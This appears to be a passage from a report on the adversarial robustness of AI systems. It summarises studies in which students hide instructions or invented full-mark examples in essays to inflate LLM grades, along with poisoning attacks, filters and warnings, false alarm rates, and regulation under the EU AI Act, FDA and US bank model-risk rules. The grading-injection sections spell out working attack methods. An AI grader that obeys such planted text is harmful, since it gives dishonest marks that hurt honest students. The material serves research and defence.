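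GPT-4.1 had given the average ninth-grade essay about 17.8 points, which left 9.2 to gain. The added sentence raised the score by roughly 70% of that. Karjus and colleagues describe this as a small investigation, not a systematic analysis. They tested one model with no protection in the prompt, so the figure shows what happens when a school takes no precautions.

One proposed safeguard is to keep human markers involved, for example by pairing a human with a machine and calling in a moderator when their marks differ widely. Estonia's upper secondary exam already sends an essay to a third marker if two humans differ by more than 30%, which would be 8.1 points on a 27-point scale. GPT-4.1 marked ninth-grade essays 1.7 points above the human average even without an injection, and with one the average essay would come out about 8.1 points too high, right at the limit. Many injected essays would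 fall below the limit, and those students would keep half of the gain when the two marks were averaged. To catch these essays, the human marker would have to notice the injected sentence, which is easy when it is visible at the end of an essay but not when the student has typed it in white on a white page.

### What works without seeing the grader?

In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) simulated a student who knows much less than most research on prompt injection assumes. The student doesn't know the model, the rubric or the questions, submits each answer once, and has to use the same planted text throughout. The team tested the attack on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real answers to each, using five language models as graders.

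The researchers tried three attacks. The first used short messages written by people, claiming, for example, that the rubric had changed or that the question was now "1 + 1 = ?". In the second, another language model wrote a message and revised it over several rounds, based on how it changed the scores on practice questions. The third placed 32 invented examples of graded work before the student's answer, all with full marks whatever their quality, and contained no command. One example was a blank answer, graded with a paragraph praising technical content that it didn't contain.

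Across all graders and subjects, the attacks raised the score 56.9% of the time. Some of these increases are probably due to chance, because the measure counts even very small ones and a language model may score the same answer slightly differently if it grades it twice. But the handwritten messages raised the score of every answer that Llama-3.1-8B graded, by an average of 40–83% of the full scale depending on the subject, which is too much to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both the handwritten and the machine-written messages more than 90% of the time, but was much more vulnerable to the invented examples.

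The attack that used feedback was the weakest overall. The attacking model could see from a score that a message had failed but not why, so it had little information to use. This is good news for exams, where students get even less feedback.

### Warnings and filters

Li and colleagues tested a warning in the grading prompt and separate models that screened each answer before grading. A school could add either defence without retraining the grader. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded with the warning and with PIGuard, the best of the screening models.

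| Grader | Handwritten message: warning | Handwritten message: PIGuard | Invented examples: warning | Invented examples: PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

The warnings changed the scores of ordinary answers by less than 1%, but they left most graders easy to manipulate. Their position may matter. One warning came before the student's answer and marked everything inside certain boundaries as untrusted. It cut Qwen3-4B's attention to the planted text by 54.5%, compared with about 30% for warnings placed after the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's output, and this comparison covered only one model.

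PIGuard did far better, but the comparison favours it because Li and colleagues assumed that every answer it caught would then receive the correct score. In practice, somebody would have to remove the planted text or mark the answer by hand. PIGuard also missed about 22% of the answers with invented examples, probably because they contain none of the commands that such filters are trained to recognise. A second screening model, which worked from a written description of what to look for, caught 95.8% of the handwritten messages but only 6.5% of the machine-written ones and 3.3% of the invented examples. A school that tested this second model only on familiar attacks would have missed these weaknesses.

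Teachers can also check the AI grader's explanation, which sometimes mentions an updated instruction, but students can anticipate this. Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Is Fooled*, added hidden instructions to real exam answers, asking the grader for a higher mark and reasons consistent with it. Copilot had given one answer 3 out of 12 for its "poor structure", but with the injection it gave the same answer 9 and praised its coverage of the key points. With an injection, DeepSeek also gave a failing answer 9, but it still described the analysis as badly underdeveloped. A teacher who read the explanations might catch the DeepSeek case but would have almost no chance of catching the Copilot one.

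### Do better models solve the problem?

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, found much less cause for concern. In roughly 40,000 grading trials on student essays and research papers, simple injections raised the scores given by three leading model families by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than ten points on the longer papers when a long injection came at the beginning or in the middle. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 points on average.

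The two sets of results are compatible. Wanjura and colleagues used plain commands, and Li and colleagues also found that a strong model could resist those. Nobody in the larger study tried the invented examples that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the graders Li and colleagues tested were also smaller or cheaper models.

Price is a poor reason to choose a less capable model to grade an important exam. Karjus and colleagues spent about $20 to have GPT-4.1 mark nearly 800 essays nine times each, or less than three cents an essay. However, more capable models are not always harder to manipulate. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025), which tested six models on about 25,000 manipulated programming assignments, reports that two small models were the most stable, while the more capable GPT-4.1 mini remained vulnerable to persuasion and role-play.

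Even a grader that resists an injection rarely reports it. In Wanjura and colleagues' trials, the leading models mentioned an injection only 1.4% of the time. A student whose attempt fails therefore gets an ordinary mark and can try something else next time. The student faces no risk unless a person or a filter finds the injected text.

The effect of an injection also depends on whether the teacher has the chatbot grade answers separately or in a batch. Milani and colleagues tested both methods on six chatbots in August 2025. When each answer had its own conversation, injections aimed at a top mark always succeeded and added 3.8–5.6 points out of 12. They succeeded 9–63% of the time and added 0.4–2.0 points when the chatbot graded a whole class's answers in one conversation. In a batch, however, one student's instruction stays in the conversation while the chatbot grades everyone else, and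 Milani and colleagues argue that this distorts classmates' grading too. Their evidence is their own ratings of how coherent the marks and explanations were, which fell sharply for some chatbots but not for others. They don't report how many marks classmates gained or lost.

The clearest cases of people using hidden prompts come from outside schools. Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that the news organisation Nikkei found seventeen research papers with hidden requests for a favourable review. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that a study of 200,000 real résumés found the practice spreading quickly in job applications, helped by online tutorials and templates. Students can copy a template as easily as job applicants can.

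### Honest students caught by a defence

Every filter will sometimes flag an honest answer. Li and colleagues' figures make it possible to work out how often. On the handwritten messages, PIGuard caught 93.9% of the injected answers with a precision of 99.6%, in a test where half the answers were injected. The share of honest answers it flagged was therefore

0.939 × (1/0.996 − 1) = 0.0038, or about 0.4%

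This is very low, but most flags can still be false alarms when attacks are rare, as with the screen for medical misinformation. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 answers.

| Answers with an injection | Caught | Honest answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 470 | 36 | 7% |
| 100 | 94 | 37 | 28% |
| 10 | 9 | 38 | 80% |

For the same reason, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) recommends using its detector of poisoned documents as a first screen rather than an automatic block. A worse filter can flag many more honest answers. When Li and colleagues used a general-purpose language model as the filter on the artificial intelligence questions, one version flagged about 22% of honest answers, while PIGuard flagged 1.4%. PIGuard's rate was higher on these questions than in the other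 subjects, perhaps because honest answers about AI can resemble instructions to an AI.

Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged answer. If one answer in 1,000 contains an injection, PIGuard flags four honest answers for every injection it catches. That rate is easily justified if a teacher reads each flagged answer, but indefensible if flagged students get a zero or are accused of cheating. Li and colleagues' screening step rejects flagged answers before grading, and in one of their warnings they instruct the grader to give the lowest score to an answer that contains only manipulation. A school that copied either method would need to add a human check.

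The rate per answer also understates the risk to a student. In a ten-question exam, a false alarm rate of 0.38% gives an honest student a 3.7% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a filter that reacts to a student's way of writing will flag that student repeatedly. This has already happened to a whole group. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) note in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* that detectors of AI-written text are unreliable and have penalised non-native speakers of English. A school should therefore count the honest students a defence flags in each group before it looks at overall accuracy.

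Graders cannot always tell from the text of an answer whether a student was cheating. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) describes nearly 16,000 simulated attempts to bluff through medical questions, most made by sampling words from the question. Three were identical to correct answers that real students had given. A rule that rejected every answer resembling a bluff would have rejected those correct answers too.

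Practice software can make the same mistake, with less dramatic consequences. Liu and colleagues suggest that a platform could pause its recommendations for students it suspects of gaming. The research they draw on links guessing to answers given in under three to five seconds. A student who has mastered the material may answer just as fast, and would then stop getting the harder exercises they had earned.

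## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could cause. It entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The most important rules for adversarial robustness are Articles 8 to 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. They take effect in December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others. Providers must comply with Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers are the companies or institutions that develop a system and put it on the market or into use. A hospital, bank or school that buys the system has fewer duties.

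### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It doesn't mention cybersecurity, although the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" could include it.

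Under Article 15(3), the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 13 requires them to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, so a buyer should learn more than the system's average accuracy.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which can include backup systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs.

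Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks as part of cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The list also includes "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning.

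The Act therefore treats most of what researchers call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They trace the split between robustness and cybersecurity to the Commission's first draft. The ethics guidelines behind that draft had treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness", and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) still does.

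The split could mislead a provider who reads only the paragraph on robustness. Adding random accounts to a payment graph might be a sensible test of resilience to errors, but it is a poor test of resilience to accounts that a fraudster has chosen.

The wording is also stricter for errors than for attacks, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have more control over their own errors than over other people's attacks. That is reasonable, but an attacker can deliberately repeat a successful attack, which is a reason to require at least as much protection against attacks as against errors.

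### Who counts as an attacker?

A hacker who breaks into a hospital's database is clearly an unauthorised third party. A student submitting an essay or a borrower filling in a loan application is a less clear case, because both have permission to use the system. If "unauthorised" means lacking that permission, paragraph 5 leaves out many attacks on grading and credit models.

A more sensible test is whether the person had permission to manipulate the result, because paragraph 5 explicitly covers inputs designed to make a model err, and the people who submit such inputs are often ordinary users. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duty has not taken effect. A dishonest employee of the provider is harder to include under either reading, because an employee isn't a third party.

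The Act's list of attacks doesn't name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits its description of an input designed to cause a mistake. False reports in a database that a medical model searches are harder to classify, because they aren't training data but become part of the model's input when the system retrieves them. Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive, so providers should still have to address known attacks that it doesn't name.

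They also propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when a program with rules written by people replaced the model. Suppose that program lists every drug that a knowledge graph links to a disease. A false link between a drug and the disease would add the drug to the list, so that vulnerability isn't specific to AI. The fake link between pregabalin and elastin would not change the list, because that attack works only through what a model learns from the surrounding links. The general duty to resist attacks covers both cases, but the specific measures listed apply only to AI-specific vulnerabilities.

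Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas most researchers test models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. This approach could miss failures that components share. For example, a medical language model and the knowledge graph used to check its answers might each pass a separate test even though one false paper could corrupt both.

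Many automated graders and clinical tools run on another company's language model. The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test their models against attacks and protect them adequately. Such testing is unlikely to show whether white text hidden in an essay raises its mark under a particular rubric, so the grader's provider still has to check this.

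### What does "appropriate" leave open?

Article 15 doesn't specify an attack budget, a test or a pass mark. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to consider the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 lets them balance different requirements and leave some risk if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law does not require complete protection, since nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to defences. But a level of protection that is appropriate now may not remain appropriate as defences improve.

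The words "where appropriate" also let the provider choose which attacks to defend against. A company that trains a model only on its own closely guarded records might decide that it needs few measures against data poisoning. The provider makes this judgement first, but an authority may later disagree.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for setting goals without metrics or acceptable thresholds. It proposes that providers decide before testing which aspect of performance has to stay stable and what changes it has to withstand. For a drug-repurposing model, the ten highest-ranked drugs might have to stay the same after somebody adds one false link. For an essay grader, the mark might have to stay within one point when a student adds hidden instructions.

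The choice of metric can decide whether a model looks robust. In the credit-scoring experiment by Niewzwaag and colleagues, the most effective attack on the transformer lowered its overall accuracy by only 5 percentage points but reduced the share of defaulters it caught by more than 25 points. A lender could report either figure as the effect of the attack. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers might choose whichever metric makes their system look best, and they want official standards to include instructions for choosing one.

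A test from safety engineering could make "appropriate" more definite. Engineers often aim to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. In Li and colleagues' grading experiments, the PIGuard filter blocked far more attacks than a warning in the prompt did, and it flagged few honest answers. The provider of a grader for university entrance exams would struggle to justify leaving out such a filter. But paying three people to mark every weekly exercise would be out of proportion to the risk.

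The engineering test of reasonable practicability fits the Act's references to balance and acceptable risk, but it isn't in the text. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and a measure can be feasible but too expensive to be reasonably practicable. Using the test might therefore make the duty weaker than the legislators intended. The test also depends on an estimate of the risk. Engineers can base this on past failures for a machine part, but past harm may be a poor guide for an AI grader, because a weakness may have gone unexploited only because nobody has posted instructions for exploiting it.

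### Which systems are high-risk?

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the Act. The first applies to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second applies to sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and grading.

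A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that authorities will probably use them as a benchmark. The table shows how the Act and the draft guidelines apply to the kinds of system discussed so far.

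| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes | Annex I |
| Drug-repurposing graph used only for laboratory research | No | Not a medical device or a listed use |
| Scoring people for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes | Annex III, point 5(b) |
| Detecting payment fraud | No | Not a listed use |
| Detecting money laundering | No, unless linked to credit scoring | Not a listed use |
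| Assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes | Annex III, point 5(c) |
| Checking health insurance claims | No | The draft separates claims management from pricing |
| Grading school exams | Yes | Annex III, point 3(b) |
| Detecting cheating in exams | Yes | Annex III, point 3(d) |

Practice software in schools is probably high-risk too. Point 3(b) covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when a school uses the results to steer students' learning, and knowledge tracing does this. Having a teacher check the results wouldn't change the classification, because under the draft guidelines a provider can't avoid it simply by adding human involvement.

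Classification depends on the use the provider intends. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside both annexes even if many people ask it about their symptoms. Under the draft, a model that scores only companies isn't high-risk either, nor is one used solely for non-essential credit such as holiday loans.

### The exception for fraud detection

Point 5(b) makes credit scoring high-risk, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a tool that spots forged bank statements or identity documents in loan applications. The exception covers only systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, but it can still apply if a lender also uses the system's output to assess creditworthiness.

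Most payment-fraud detectors would fall outside Annex III even without the fraud-detection exception in point 5(b). That point covers systems that assess whether people can repay a loan, which a model that looks for stolen payments doesn't do. Annex III is an exhaustive list, and payment fraud isn't on it. Removing the exception would, however, extend point 5(b) to some tools that check loan applications.

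Health insurance has no such exception. If a pricing system has a built-in fraud detector, the whole system is high-risk unless the detector counts as a distinct system. But the detectors that Choi and colleagues attacked checked medical claims after treatment, which the draft treats as claims management, so they would probably fall outside the high-risk category too.

The Act classifies systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and an active attacker doesn't make a system high-risk. Article 15 is therefore likely to cover software that helps pupils practise algebra but not a bank's main defence against organised fraud. Assessing systems by attackers' motives and access would lead to nearly the opposite result.

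There are good reasons to leave fraud detection out. Banks lose money when their detectors fail, so they already have an incentive to improve them. Fraudsters change tactics quickly, and a formal assessment after every major redesign could slow a bank's response. Financial supervisors also have their own requirements.

The bank's incentive is incomplete, though, because customers and merchants bear some of the losses. False alarms can also do serious harm. In a system like Tencent's, which acts immediately on high-confidence scores, a fraud ring might get an honest customer blocked by creating suspicious links to that customer's account. The Act treats software that detects cheating by students as high-risk, so it is hard to see why software that can cut people off from their money should generally be exempt.

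The draft guidelines don't make clear whether Article 15 covers a fraud detector that screens applicants for a credit-scoring model. A lender might use one model to detect forged income statements and another to score the applicants who pass. A forgery that fools the first model gives the second a false income, yet only the scoring model appears to need protection under Article 15. Another part of the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. If the lender builds both models into a single process, that rule could make Article 15 apply to the forgery detector too, despite the exception.

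### New dates and an unsettled rule for medical devices

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, life and health insurance, and education, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other products under Annex I. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 15.

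Systems already on the market by those dates generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a provider could keep selling a grader released in November 2027 without meeting Article 15. The recital that explains this doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a design change.

Medical devices remain in the part of Annex I to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the Medical Device Regulation, which includes the AI Act's requirements, so that it doesn't need two separate approvals. However, the Commission can limit AI Act duties, including those in Article 15, where product laws already give equal or better protection. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt rules specifying where they do.

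The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further, revising the device rules and amending the AI Act's list of product laws. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the proposal would make device law the primary framework for these devices. The Omnibus has already made a similar change for machinery, where most of the AI Act no longer applies directly and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules. A company designing a diagnostic system for sale in 2028 will therefore probably need to address attacks, but it can't be sure which law will set the details.

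### Standards that don't exist yet

European product laws usually set broad goals and leave the technical detail to standards. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show in some other way that its system meets the law.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for separate standards on robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the two organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only a standard on quality management, and the rest were still in development. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation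 on it goes well. In that case, they leave comments from the consultation for the next version.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), matters most for adversarial robustness. Its catalogue entry shows that it went to enquiry in May 2026. The summary of the draft in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists the same attacks as paragraph 5 and adds organisational measures. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Such criteria would help a bank decide whether its credit model can resist ten fake accounts, but they may not help it decide how many fake accounts the model should resist.

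The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following a published standard gives providers a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. Before that, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will be specific enough. An existing technical report on the robustness of neural networks gives only an overview of assessment methods. They recommend general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific ones for each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests to which providers can contribute. This approach would suit relational-reasoning models, because an attack budget counted in fake accounts means little for an essay grader. Because robustness and cybersecurity have separate standards, each committee may also leave adversarial testing to the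 other.

Providers can also show that they meet the cybersecurity requirement without using an AI standard. A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts to the extent that it covers what Article 15 requires. The Omnibus also amends the AI Act to link it to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products in general. A high-risk system that meets those rules, with a declaration covering the relevant requirements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. How much this shows about adversarial robustness will depend on whether the provider considered attacks such as planted links and hidden instructions, or only conventional break-ins.

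### Does the Act demand a guarantee?

The opening sentence of paragraph 5 is the closest the Act comes to demanding a guarantee. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attack and doesn't add "where appropriate". On a strict reading, any successful attack would prove that the provider broke the law.

The rest of the text makes this reading unlikely. Paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and Article 9 allows for some remaining risk. Paragraph 5 itself includes measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, which would be unnecessary if no attack could succeed.

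The Act requires suitable measures, but Article 15 does not require a robustness certificate. A certificate could still be strong evidence that a provider's measures are adequate, and authorities might expect one if certificates became part of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Until then, providers can sell a high-risk system that they know some attacks will fool, if they can show that their defences are appropriate and the remaining risk is acceptable.

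## What do health, banking and education authorities ask for?

The EU AI Act leaves most fraud detectors to financial supervisors, and medical device law may set the detailed requirements for medical AI. Authorities in health, banking and education already regulate or advise on the software their sectors use. Most of their documents cover break-ins, faults and unsafe content, and few mention people who manipulate a model through its ordinary inputs.

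### Connected medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, sets cybersecurity requirements for any "cyber device" that needs such a review. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker might exploit. Diagnostic software that runs in the cloud would almost certainly count.

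The manufacturer must send the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also release patches and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. It must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

These duties are binding, but they suit ordinary code better than they suit learned models. A bill of materials would list the software that stores a knowledge graph, but section 524B doesn't require it to list the papers behind the graph's links. Learned models are also harder to patch, since nothing that Alber and colleagues tried significantly improved a poisoned language model.

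The FDA came closer to addressing adversarial robustness in January 2025, when it published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft lists data poisoning, model evasion, model theft and data leaks as threats. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their security tests address the risks to the model. Its examples of such tests include fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the software large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in.

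Neither test would be likely to expose an attack like Scorpius. The fake abstract about pregabalin was well formed, and an attacker can publish a paper without breaking into anything. A manufacturer could design a better test for its own product. For a system that retrieves chest X-rays, for example, it could poison 1% of the database and report how far accuracy falls. But the draft sets no attack budget or acceptable loss of accuracy, so the manufacturer would have to propose both and defend them to the FDA.

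The FDA had not finalised the draft by the end of 2025. FDA guidance is advisory even when final, so a final version would not by itself oblige anyone to test for poisoning. The binding requirement is still section 524B, whose "reasonable assurance" standard is about as open-ended as the "appropriate level" in Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

The FDA's powers also don't cover some of the systems most open to manipulation. Federal law excludes hospital administrative software, including billing software, from the definition of a medical device. The dispute over AI and upcoding is therefore outside the FDA's remit, although providers' incentive to influence a model is best documented in billing. A drug-repurposing graph that only researchers use isn't a device either.

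Another exclusion covers some software that advises health professionals, provided it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A language model that shows a doctor the papers behind its advice might qualify. The exclusion makes sense for accidental errors, which a doctor can catch by reading the sources, but it works less well if an attacker wrote one of them.

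### What SR 26-2 covers

US banks have had guidance on managing their models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the original version, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, so banks now have one set of general principles for all of these models.

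SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It explicitly includes AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it covers a graph neural network that scores payments for fraud. It excludes generative AI, such as a language model that reads loan applications, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them, such as a limit on transfers from new accounts. A fraudster has to get past both the rules and the model, but the guidance covers only the model.

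The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

### Would validation find an attack?

SR 26-2 describes several ways to check a model but doesn't mention adversarial testing. Developers can test the model on data they held back from training or on data from a later period. Validators then examine its design and assumptions, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. After launch, the bank monitors whether changes in its customers, products or markets have made the model less accurate.

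Comparing outputs with real outcomes is a good way to find honest errors, but an attack can distort the record of outcomes too. Take the earlier example in which a detector misses 220 of 1,000 frauds, 180 of them because they use a pattern that evades it. Suppose the bank eventually learns of the other 40 but never discovers those 180. Its records then contain only 820 frauds, of which the detector caught 780, so its measured success rate is

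780 / 820 = 95.1%

The attack lowered the true rate from 95% to 78%, but a monitoring team would see no decline. Money laundering is especially prone to this problem because there may be no victim to complain.

Comparing a model with others can also mislead a bank. The Federal Reserve lists such benchmarking as a practical alternative when a model's theory is hard to evaluate. GraphSAGE, for example, compared well with the other insurance fraud detectors until Choi and colleagues attacked it.

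SR 11-7 didn't call for adversarial tests either, but it recommended sensitivity analysis, which measures how much small changes in the inputs alter the output. It also recommended testing models outside ordinary conditions. Both are closer to a robustness test than anything SR 26-2 names. A bank that tried sensitivity analysis on the four-account example would have found that adding three accounts could clear a fraudster.

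A validator who wanted to run an attack test could still justify it under the new guidance. SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. It also recommends examining the assumptions behind a model. One assumption behind a GNN is that a customer's links are informative, so a validator could ask how many links to honest users a fraudster would need to fool the bank's detector.

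The Federal Reserve also warns that models can fail together if they rely on the same data or methods. If a bank's fraud detector and credit model use the same payment graph, a single set of fake accounts might cause errors in both. A bank that validated the models separately would probably miss this shared weakness.

Banks generally validate a model before using it, but SR 26-2 allows a bank to use one earlier if the business need is urgent. The bank can then restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete. This is particularly useful for fraud detection because a bank could respond to a new fraud pattern in days, but it could also deploy a detector before anyone has looked for its weaknesses.

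### How much force does the guidance have?

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. However, the Federal Reserve adds in a footnote that supervisors may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. To act on an easily fooled detector, an examiner would therefore have to show that it endangered the bank or broke some other rule, not just that the bank had never tested it against attacks.

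Examiners' room for criticism also narrowed in August 2026, when the OCC and FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Supervision of this kind gives little weight to customers' losses. If an attack on a fraud detector cost customers $20 million at a bank with $100 billion in assets, the loss would equal 0.02% of the bank's assets and might not count as a material risk to the bank, even if some customers lost their savings.

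The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue. She was concerned that the policies could prevent oversight from keeping up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The label "guidance" may also understate a document's influence. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The article supports the decision to stop applying the old framework to language models, but objects that regulators removed it without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests generative and agentic AI, because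 banks have to operate safely.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC supplied a partial replacement on 4 November 2026, when its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. The term follows an executive order and doesn't imply that a system surpasses human beings.

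The OCC discloses that it wrote the framework with the help of AI and had a person review, edit and approve it. James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It may still influence them, since Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

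The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI, since SR 26-2 already covers other models. If a bank uses a GNN to score payments and an AI agent to investigate the alerts, SR 26-2 would therefore cover the GNN and the framework would cover the agent.

The framework suggests that cybersecurity controls may extend to the integrity of data and models, secure development, monitoring, and recovery after an incident. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its "attack surface", the parts of a system that an attacker can exploit. This is a sensible way to think about prompt injection. An instruction hidden in a customer's message could move money if the agent reading it can send payments, but it would do much less damage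 if the agent can only draft a reply for an employee.

Under the framework, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests depend on how material the use is. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Such events may become more common when a system is under attack.

SR 26-2 treats complexity as a source of risk, whereas the OCC framework lets a bank classify a use by its possible consequences, the authority given to the AI and the degree of human oversight. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts. The OCC's approach is better for assessing the risk of deliberate attacks, because even a very simple model can be easy to fool.

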